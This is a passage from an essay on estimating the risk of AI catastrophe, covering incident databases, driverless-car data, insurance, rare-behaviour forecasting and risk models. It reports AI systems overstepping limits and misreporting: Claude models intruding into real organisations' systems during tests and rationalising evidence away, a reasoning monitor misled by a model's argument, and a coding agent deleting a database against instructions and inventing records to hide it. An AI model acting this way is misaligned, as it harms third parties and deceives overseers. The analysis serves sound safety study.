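| A new medicine | None | Usually not | For some patients | Varies | Clinical trials |
| Modified crops | Incomplete | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Searches for local damage |
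| The collider | Growing black hole | Yes | Yes | Cosmic rays | Old white dwarfs |

The collider looked like a serious case until physicists checked the precedent, which removed most of the worry. The check took a long paper, but that was a small burden compared with abandoning the machine or being wrong.

Genetically modified crops are a less settled case. Their genes can spread and may be impossible to recall, but nobody has given a convincing account of how this would lead to worldwide ruin. The strongest part of the warning is that growing the same few varieties everywhere exposes the food supply to a single disease. That danger exists with conventional crops too, and farmers can reduce it by planting more varieties. On present evidence, the conditions support testing each new crop and watching for local damage, but not a general ban.

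Sunstein would probably say that these conditions turn the precautionary principle into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and to a large extent they do. They identify which dangers deserve a serious estimate, but people must still compare that estimate with the risks of the alternatives. Sunstein himself accepts a requirement of "scientific plausibility" and thinks that unlikely catastrophes deserve careful attention.

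Taleb and colleagues would object to requiring a mechanism, because the worst surprises are the ones nobody has described. They think it is enough to show that harm could spread everywhere, without knowing what the harm would be. The history of chlorofluorocarbons gives this view some support. Manufacturers began selling them as refrigerants around 1930, but nobody explained how they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974, so the gases would have failed the first condition for more than forty years.

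Even when nobody can name a mechanism for harm, we can take inexpensive precautions, such as introducing new products gradually and measuring where they end up. This is better than treating every widely used product as a possible threat to civilisation, which would again apply the argument to every new technology. Gradual introduction alone might not have exposed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons, which built up over decades, but earlier measurements of the gases in the air might have led chemists to ask sooner what became of them. Sunstein supports precautions that cost little, and Taleb and colleagues want new things to fail locally before they can fail everywhere, so both sides could accept much of this approach.

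## AI's harm record since 2022

AI already has a record, unlike the collider before its first run. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a billion people now use AI, and at least two organisations list the harm it does. Nothing on their lists comes close to a global catastrophe. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the lists contain and how much harm we should have expected by now.

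### What the incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database collects reports of cases in which AI harmed people or nearly did. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It has grown even faster in 2026, with editors adding 148 entries from May to July and about 210 more by mid-November.

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 entries by theme. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27), political manipulation (25), errors in court filings and other formal records (19), and vehicles and robots (18). Eleven involved AI-assisted hacking or AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision.

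Daniel Atherton warns that these groups do not measure how often each harm happens. Kosovo appears many times because he noticed reports of faked videos around its election and then searched the local press for earlier ones. Some entries describe events from years earlier. The database also relies heavily on English-language media, so it misses much of what happens elsewhere.

The entries also differ enormously in scale. One concerns a Florida couple who received a scammer's AI-generated picture of their missing puppy. Another concerns a Taiwanese ring that, prosecutors say, used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. A third concerns a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Because each counts as one incident, dividing 362 incidents by a billion users would give an almost meaningless rate of about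 one in three million a year.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second list, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses software to find incidents in the world's news. It held about 19,565 entries by early December 2026, some 1,900 more than in mid-September. The monitor also counts hazards, and a hazard can be a mere prediction. For example, the software logged a hazard when Elon Musk said in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity.

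OECD's entry *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* also records a warning. In February 2026, Taleb told investors that AI could bankrupt software companies and that markets underestimated the danger. The entry classes his warning as an "AI hazard" because the harm had not happened yet. A count that includes warnings goes up when people worry more, so it can't be independent evidence that the worry is justified.

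According to the monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence that harm is declining, because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about other AI topics, such as company profits.

Surveys depend less on the press. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2025, the same as in 2024, but the share of those organisations with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The lists and the survey show that AI causes many kinds of harm and that people report more harms each year. We can't tell from them whether a given use of AI has become more dangerous, or how bad the worst case could be.

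### Driverless cars

Frequency data are much more informative about driverless taxis. By June 2026, the American company Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Over the same distance in the same areas, human drivers would have been in about 1,020 crashes that injured someone. Waymo's cars were in about 180, or 82% fewer. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Even with so few crashes, the data exclude, at the usual 95% level, a rate above about 13% of the human one.

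Waymo compiled these figures itself, but from legally required crash reports that others can check. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million earlier miles. The study found that the cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, although their rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

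Counting works here because injury crashes are common, mostly separate and limited in size. There is also a human crash rate to compare with.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. The cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). A more important limit on applying the lesson elsewhere is that all the cars run much the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake for the same reason on the same day, which human drivers rarely do.

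In June 2026 Waymo recalled cars because their software could drive them at speed into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software could fail to recognise the zones or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the recall covered all 3,871 cars with the affected generation of the system, and that five of the events leading to it happened on a single day.

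For a fault that strikes the whole fleet at once, the exposure is a few years of operation, or perhaps the number of software updates, rather than 271 million miles. Similarly, 200 chemical tanks count as one site when a fire would burn them all. If a bad update gave each car a 5% chance of injuring someone before Waymo could stop the fleet, there would be about 190 injury crashes in one day. That is more than in the whole record so far, and the risk would not have shown up in the earlier crash statistics.

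### What insurers see

Chatbots and agents have no standard unit of use like the mile for cars. In July 2026, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to construct one in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They averaged four signs of trouble: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two sets of figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on banned accounts and harmful content. They then averaged several measures of use, including user numbers, the amount of text models processed and companies' spending on AI.

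From 2023 to 2025, the index of AI incidents grew 3.8-fold and the index of AI use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any one series gave a fall of between 69% and 89%, so the decline doesn't depend on a single source.

The size of the fall is much less certain, because there are only three yearly figures and the incident index mixes real injuries with bans that may have prevented some. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the press increasingly ignores ordinary failures, which would make the technology look safer than it is. The only comparison within one company shows a smaller fall. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's actions against harmful content rose 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%. This ratio is also hard to interpret, because a company that looks harder for abuse will find more of it.

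The largest losses grew even as incidents per use fell. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honour for a customer. In 2025 a Minnesota solar company sued Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

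The largest loss should grow somewhat as incidents increase, because more incidents mean more draws from the tail. With a tail index of 1.1, 3.8 times as many incidents would typically make the largest loss a little over three times as large. The rise from one refund to tens of millions was far larger. But these examples are a handful of prominent cases, several of which rest on allegations, so they don't show how fat the tail is.

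A falling incident rate doesn't by itself show that harm per use is falling. An 80% drop in incidents per use reduces harm per use only if the average incident is less than five times as harmful as before, and so short a record may not show whether it is. Trout and colleagues worry most about losses that hit many customers at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments.

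Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than about $50 billion. This is fairly weak evidence of danger, because insurers also avoid risks they can't price. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in insurance, also argue for a much larger market in AI cover. But insurers have reason to want accurate estimates, because one that mistakes a fat tail for a thin one can go bankrupt.

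### The case for reassurance

Someone who finds the record reassuring can point first to its breadth. For four years, people of every kind, including criminals, have used AI for almost everything they could think of. Use has grown so quickly that, assuming a steady growth rate, about 78% of use from 2023 to 2025 occurred in 2025. The record therefore isn't mainly about the primitive chatbots of 2022.

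Some early fears also proved wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, because people might use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who predicted serious harm from that release should have lost some confidence in their judgement.

Developers have also corrected many faults as they appeared. Waymo changed its software after the construction-zone events, and AI companies retrain models that misbehave. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a system, releasing it and learning from its failures takes about eight months for AI agents, compared with 45 years for aeroplanes and 50 for nuclear plants. Rocket engineers halved their failure rate about every 40 flights by fixing what had gone wrong. An industry that learns every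 few months from mostly small failures could become safe much sooner than one that takes decades.

All of this is good evidence about the harms AI already causes. It suggests that a typical chatbot request is less likely to lead to harm than it was in 2023, and that operators can usually fix what goes wrong.

### The case for the turkey

People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly fear systems that are more capable than those in the record and act on their own for longer. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. If the danger appears only when a system can carry out a long plan without help, most of the record comes from systems that couldn't, and we should have expected little harm from them whether or not the danger is real.

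The improvements don't rule out a more serious fault either. Developers have every reason to remove faults that annoy customers or attract lawsuits, whether or not a worse one remains. In the same way, a farmer may treat a turkey's infected foot and still intend to slaughter it. Rapid improvement also makes the record less informative, because each new generation of models builds up only a few months of evidence before the next one replaces it.

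The record also looks better than it would have without precautions. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a Claude model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. The company restricted access at first so that defenders could repair their software. If few attacks followed, we would learn little from that about what would have happened after an open release.

The weakness of the turkey reading is that no number of quiet years can refute it. Each time AI reaches a feared level of capability and no disaster follows, the reading's supporters can raise the threshold a little. To make it worth acting on, they have to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. Someone who thinks the danger lies in agents that work alone for weeks should be prepared to worry less if such agents become common and several years pass without even a serious near miss.

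### How far the record should move belief

The two readings are easier to judge by taking one danger at a time and asking how probable the record so far would be if that danger were real. The table does this for someone who starts out giving each hypothesis a 50% probability and assumes that the record would certainly be clean if the hypothesis were false. The rates are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Relevant exposure | Chance of no disaster if true | Belief afterwards |
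|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot gives enough help for mass killings, about one a year | 4 years | 2% | 2% |
| The same, but only with models from the past year | 1 year | 37% | 27% |
| A fault shared by many agents causes a disaster once in ten years | 2 years | 82% | 45% |
| Humans lose control only to systems more capable than any so far | None | 100% | 50% |

**Mass misuse.** No terrorist or criminal has yet killed thousands of people with help from AI. This is strong evidence that ordinary chatbots haven't made mass murder possible for just anyone. If one user in ten million wanted to kill thousands of people, a billion users would include a hundred of them. If each had a 1% chance of succeeding each year with AI's help, we would expect about four such attacks by now. The evidence is much weaker for the newest models, which have been available for less time and which companies guard more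 carefully, and it is barely relevant to models that don't exist yet.

The record should increase concern about smaller crimes. Fraud with cloned voices and faked faces is already routine. In December 2026 the OECD's monitor listed an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks that affected 4,600 people and organisations. The monitor's summaries are machine-written and don't show how much the AI contributed, and hackers broke into government networks long before AI could help them. A single case like this is therefore modest evidence that AI makes attackers more dangerous, but there are now many such cases.

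Small accidents with AI agents are common enough to count. Trout and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's database after its user had told it to make no changes, then invented about 4,000 records to cover this up. The record also puts an upper limit on how often a single agent could cause a disaster on its own. If people have given agents a billion tasks, and one task in a million caused a billion-dollar loss, there would have been about a thousand such losses, and companies could not have hidden them all.

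That reasoning fails for a fault in a model that thousands of companies use at once. The number of tasks completed matters little for this risk, just as the number of miles driven matters little for the risk of a bad Waymo update. Agents have been in wide use for only about two years, so a shared failure that happens once a decade would probably not have happened yet. Someone who thought it 50% likely that such failures happen once a decade should therefore lower that estimate only slightly, to 45%.

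Many different claims are called "loss of control". The record refutes the crudest one, that any system able to hold a conversation would soon try to seize power and succeed. It is almost no evidence for or against the claim that people will lose control of much more capable systems, because both believers and sceptics expected the past four years to pass without it. Whether someone was 5% or 90% sure of that claim in 2022, they should not have become more or less sure merely because nothing has happened.

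Smaller failures are also worth looking for. If developers can't reliably keep their models within limits, such failures should appear before a catastrophe, as damaged O-rings did before the Challenger disaster.

### The near misses of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests, and it later found a fourth case. The models' task was to attack fictional targets. Anthropic told them that they had no internet access, but an error in the test setup gave them access. The intrusions were real, so they were near misses only in relation to something much worse.

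Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In its September assessment, it instead judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because they had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete an exercise. The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. When researchers replayed the episode, the model stopped only when given unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

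The estimated rate of this behaviour depends on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three incidents among about 141,000 test runs, or one in 47,000. It then searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the four already known, or one in 120 million. Most of those records came from situations in which a model had no opportunity to do anything similar, so the second figure is less reassuring than it sounds. The best denominator would be the number of runs in which a model was trying to break into something and could reach the internet, which must be much smaller than either total.

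Similar incidents also occurred outside the one faulty test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it was meant to have internet access. In late October, a safety-testing firm's agents, which used publicly available models, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff.

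As with the shuttle, a near miss is evidence about both the chance that a dangerous fault appears and the chance that the fault then leads to disaster. The incidents should considerably raise estimates of the first. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that current training reliably stops models from doing harm to finish a task. If serious incidents like these had a 10% chance of occurring with reliable training and an 80% chance without it, that person should now be about 89% sure that the training is unreliable. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour before, and its tests before release had not indicated anything this severe.

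The evidence on the second chance is mixed. The models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. This is evidence against their already having secret aims, but it is weaker than four independent cases would provide, because all four involved one company's models and one partner's tests. One model stopped after identifying its target as real. But when researchers reran that episode from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

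Unlike NASA with its eroded O-rings, Anthropic has treated the incidents as failures. It has added tests for this behaviour, tightened its monitoring and given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. In a simulated version of the worst incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. This is a clear improvement on a fault that had already been noticed, but 30% is still a high rate.

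Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that come with its public models, as is usual in such tests. It calculates that some of these safeguards would have blocked all three incidents it studied closely. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because Mythos 5's written argument that nothing was real misled the monitor as well. The same flaw that led the model to do harm would thus have disabled a system meant to catch it, much as one careless maintenance crew can disable two cooling systems.

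## Estimating the risk of AI catastrophe without a record of one

The near misses of 2026 exposed faults in particular models, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so published estimates of the risk cannot rest on a record of past ones. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated such risks and tried to persuade one another, though few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters said almost zero.

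### The dispute over the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay on their site AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster could justify these figures with a record of similar events or a reliable theory. Extinction through AI resembles nothing on record. Physics lets astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to one large enough to ruin the world's agriculture, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

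That leaves personal judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor show why a track record cannot help here. If two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%, that forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. For the same reason, a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million can't prove the skill needed to justify that figure either.

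Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. They deliberately leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low. In their view, only people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates.

The spread of estimates matters less for some decisions than for others. Both medians are far above 1 in 10,000, the break-even chance for giving up 1% of consumption to prevent a near-total loss, so they would support a modest programme that removed the risk. But they are not enough to decide whether to halt AI development, which would cost much more and might not work.

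The economist Tyler Cowen also starts from ignorance, but concludes that "We should take the plunge." He argues that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, and that extinction through AI is a distant possibility, like every other imagined future. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that "we have no idea what will happen" does not imply "it will be fine". He argues that if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, the lack of data on alien starships would reassure nobody.

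Alexander also shows how easily people can choose a convenient base rate. None of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But by his count, a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. His own estimate of the risk is 33%.

Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his rule of assigning 50% under total ignorance doesn't work. Applied separately to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", it gives probabilities that add up to 150%. He also misses Cowen's better point, that destruction is easier to describe than a complicated world that carries on. If so, people who spend years constructing scenarios will tend to become too pessimistic. That is a reason to lower one's estimate of the risk somewhat, though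 by an unknown amount.

In *What are the odds?*, Marco Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk, where we know the odds, from uncertainty, where we do not know them or they may not exist. Grossi starts with a model by three other philosophers in which any of four things could save humanity: AI stops improving, people ban it, its goals turn out to be harmless, or people detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the previous ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5^4, or 6.25%.

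But people may have to use AI to oversee AI, and that oversight would fail if the AI's goals were harmful. Allowing for this raises the figure to 9.4%, and allowing for a similar overlap with a ban raises it to 10.4%. Adding four ways to survive that nobody has thought of would instead reduce the original figure to 0.39%. The highest of these figures is about 27 times the lowest, without any new evidence about AI. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give even a range, only a probability that depends on what we assume about the missing possibilities. This is a strong objection to starting from 50% and multiplying, but a weaker one against someone who has evidence about one of the original four ways to survive, such as tests of how often oversight fails.

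Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander, and Grossi all accept that there is no established base rate. Their main factual disagreement is whether reasoning through scenarios tells us much. Alexander thinks it can support an estimate, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider the forecasters' reasoning no better than anyone else's speculation. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast. A reader commented under their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim separately, and it needs as much support as the forecasts they reject.

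Measurement cannot settle the disagreement about the burden of proof, because it depends on how much weight we give to developers' freedom and to the safety of people who never agreed to the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on people who want restrictions, because they think a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Taleb's precautionary rule places it on people who create a danger of worldwide ruin. The disagreement matters least for policies that would be worth having at any plausible level of risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support.

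### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Researchers can make more progress on the narrower question of how a model will behave over billions of uses when they can test it only thousands of times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) approaches this question with a four-step method based on extreme value theory.

1. For each test query, measure the chance p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 would almost certainly pass an ordinary test on it, but here p is 1 in 10,000 instead of zero.
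2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for more dangerous queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Then fit a straight line. Extreme value theory allows three basic shapes for the largest values, and the line is right for one of them, the Gumbel distribution.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the most dangerous of n queries.

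On such a line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, and in this invented example it halves.

| Queries | Chance that the most dangerous one succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 3 | Forecast |

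Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly reveal no failures. The method still detects the danger because it measures how close each query comes to causing one, much as engineers could have learned more from the depth of O-ring erosion than from the number of safe landings.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. In most tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating any text. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be.

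The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Their average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by much more, although mostly for very small probabilities. A lognormal curve fitted to all the test scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled complete answers and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

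They also tested whether instructions that give a model a role, such as health assistant, could make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 where no instruction in the test set had made the model favour the bad action, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

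This work has a great advantage over the study of epidemics, because researchers can generate another 90,000 queries to test whether a power law or a lognormal fits the data better, whereas epidemic researchers are limited to the outbreaks that occur.

### Where the forecasts fail

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced the forecast's errors to three sources. Chance variation in the ten highest scores usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the true tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. The third source, a kind of query too rare to appear in the test, is the most dangerous because it makes the forecast too low, possibly by a great deal.

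They tried the method on real user prompts that had been marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050. Jones and colleagues think their line could extend to billions of queries, which would be an extrapolation by a factor of a million from a test of 1,000.

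Will Schwarzer and Scott Niekum propose retraining the model until its riskiest scores follow the line. They tested this in a game where a language model has to keep a password secret and about one prompt in 300 is an unusually effective attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains no such attack, while a set of 891 usually contains at least one. Retraining cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so the typical error fell about eightfold. In a second experiment, with an agent avoiding traps on a grid, the squared error fell 14-fold.

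A model can become more predictable without becoming safer. When Schwarzer and Niekum left a safeguard out of the training, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. With the safeguard, that chance fell almost to zero. They also checked whether the model had learned to leak the password later in its reply instead, and found no leaks in 8,064 samples. But their largest model had only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and they tested it on the kinds of task it had trained on.

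Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that queries in testing and deployment come from the same distribution. But attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and people give new models tasks they never gave earlier models. Retraining can account for such a change only if developers already have examples of the new queries. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

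Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not give the probability of a catastrophe. A developer could learn from it how likely a model is to reveal a recipe, but not whether anyone would use the recipe or how many people would die. Nor could the developer use it to predict the behavior of a future model with abilities that today's models lack, because tests of today's model are not samples of the future model's behavior.

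### Risk models built from judgement

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to cover every step from a model's abilities to harm in the world. Reactor analysts can combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also develop new ways to fail on its own. Wisakanto and colleagues compare such a system to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

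Because there is no record of an AI catastrophe, assessors start by listing a system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can access. They trace how each might lead to harm, then work backwards from possible harms to find routes they missed. They place each likelihood in a broad band, typically covering a factor of ten, and write down the assumptions behind it.

Broad ranges represent uncertainty more honestly than exact figures, but the uncertainty multiplies when a disaster takes several steps. If it takes four, and the chance of each, given the earlier ones, is between 1% and 10%, the chance of all four is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. Estimating each step can still show which one most needs a safeguard, but not that the list of routes to disaster is complete.

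*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and compares two newer approaches. One breaks a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. Analysts estimate these from past attacks, then ask experts how much an AI model with given test scores would change those estimates. Language models fill the role of some of the experts. The other approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others. It handles dependence between events better, but a standard network can't represent feedback, and analysts must specify 1,024 probabilities for an event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions.

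Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice using AI has a 10% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. But if an AI model good enough for one step is good enough for all five, the attack could succeed once in ten attempts. In a risk model with ten parameters, someone would need to check 45 pairs for dependence.

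These methods are best suited to cyberattacks, because there is at least a record of attacks before AI. Even that record is becoming less useful as a baseline, since attackers now use AI in ways that nobody reports. Jackson and colleagues found no agreed way to build such models or test whether their results are right.

Another proposal is to use data from similar systems when there are too few data on a new one. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers a warehouse that replaces its order pickers with AI-controlled robots. Until there are enough data on the new robots, the analyst uses figures for older machines and adds a small chance of an extreme failure drawn from a fat-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that chance and the shape of the tail.

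The borrowed figures therefore describe ordinary delays, while the figures for disasters come from experts. Suppose one order in 1,000 suffers an extreme delay of at least 100 hours. With a tail index of 2, these extreme delays add 0.2 hours to the average delay per order. With an index of 1.1 they add 1.1 hours, and with an index of 1 the average is infinite. Perrier suggests revising the figures as data arrive, which is sensible for late orders but not for a disaster that may happen only once.

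### Perrier's model of sudden jumps

Perrier has also proposed a formal model of thresholds. In Perrier (2025), *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a control variable z fluctuates at random. Below a critical value z*, the AI system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing a loss Y. The main theorem states that for large losses

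P(Y > y) = P(z > z* + h(y))

where h(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of an enormous loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, so anyone who keeps z safely below z* has also dealt with the tail.

None of the model's inputs comes from measurements of an AI system. Perrier leaves open what z is, but suggests it could be computing power, the strength of attacks on a system, or how independently the system acts. Nobody has measured z*, how much z fluctuates, or how the loss depends on the jump.

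The model also has a mathematical problem. If h(y) shrinks to zero, the chance of exceeding y never falls below the chance of crossing the threshold, however large y is. Taken literally, this means that every crossing causes an infinite loss. In Perrier's own example, the jump instead grows as the square root of z − z*, so the loss is close to zero just past the threshold and becomes huge only if z goes far beyond it. The losses then have a fat tail only if z itself can take extreme values, so the threshold doesn't produce the tail. The model describes one way in which AI risk might jump, but gives no reason to think that a jump is near.

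### AI judged by the conditions for a serious case

None of these methods yields a trustworthy probability of AI catastrophe. We can still ask whether the fear meets the conditions that separated the collider from the falling pencil: a mechanism, harm that spreads, irreversibility, no reassuring precedent, and observations that would lower the estimate.

The mechanism for deliberate misuse is fairly clear. Someone uses a model to plan an attack or design a pathogen, and the defences fail. Researchers can test several of these steps separately. The mechanism for losing control of AI has larger gaps. It usually requires AI to become smarter than people, perhaps by improving itself, while having goals that people have failed to detect or correct.

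The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls predictions that AI will outsmart us by 2030 "completely baseless", because nobody can say what operations a machine would need to perform to build a smarter one. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) replies that by this standard nobody could expect any invention before making it, and quotes Taleb's joke that anyone who can predict the wheel already knows how to build one. Developers of language models could not have listed the operations needed to translate a poem, yet the models learned to do it. Hattiangadi's objection is a good reason to distrust precise dates, but it doesn't show that AI can't outsmart us.

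AI failures can spread more readily than failures of most technologies, because software is easy to copy and thousands of companies can run the same faulty model at once. Sceptics answer that people can switch computers off, and that software still needs a way to affect the physical world. These objections are reasonable for an isolated chatbot, but less so for agents that can already break into other organisations' systems.

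Human extinction would be irreversible, but most of the failures leading up to it would not be. Whether a failure can be reversed depends partly on how developers release their models, because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall one whose weights it has published.

Those who think the risk of AI catastrophe is low cite earlier inventions, and those who think it is high cite earlier human species that died out. Neither precedent fits, because earlier inventions did not make plans and earlier human species did not design their successors or test them first. Physicists could compare particle colliders with cosmic rays because they knew which differences mattered and could correct for them. Nobody can yet do the same for an AI system more capable than its makers.

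Claims about AI catastrophe do worst on the last condition, that evidence could count against them. Claims about misuse would be weakened if, for example, capable models became freely available and serious attacks did not increase. The general claim that AI will one day escape control is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what would make them worry less, such as harmful actions in realistic tests becoming rarer with each generation of models. Sceptics should also say what would make them worry more. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of events that people can check within a few years, which would suit both sides.

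The fear of AI catastrophe is therefore much better founded than the fear of the pencil, and specific enough to justify more testing. But we have no evidence about AI comparable to the white dwarfs, which allowed physicists to settle whether the collider was safe.

### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb has not applied his own precautionary rule to AI. In a 2024 interview with Joseph Walker, he saw no immediate reason to stop AI. He said that robots could not climb stairs, that a robot takeover was a stretch of the imagination, and that people could shut down their computers. Walker objected that an AI able to automate AI research might soon solve problems such as robotics. Taleb replied, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that," and said that constraints should come only then. Later he asked Walker to let him know "once AI starts multiplying."

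This is partly consistent with his views on genetically modified crops. He opposes planting them but not studying them, and his rule would not apply to an AI that cannot multiply.

But Taleb and the people he was answering disagree about whether AI could come to multiply. He waits for evidence that AI is dangerous, although elsewhere he asks for evidence of safety when the tail is unknown. Evidence of danger may come too late, as it does for his turkey, which has no reason to fear the butcher until he arrives. Taleb might fairly answer that the mechanism is too speculative, but his critics say the same about his concerns over genetically modified crops.

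Taleb's later warnings about AI are financial. In February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he said that the rise in share prices relied too heavily on a few AI companies and that investors should protect themselves against a steep fall. In October, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026, in Ukrainian), he said that people who buy shares in any company connected with AI are naive, because the pioneers of a technology rarely make the profits.
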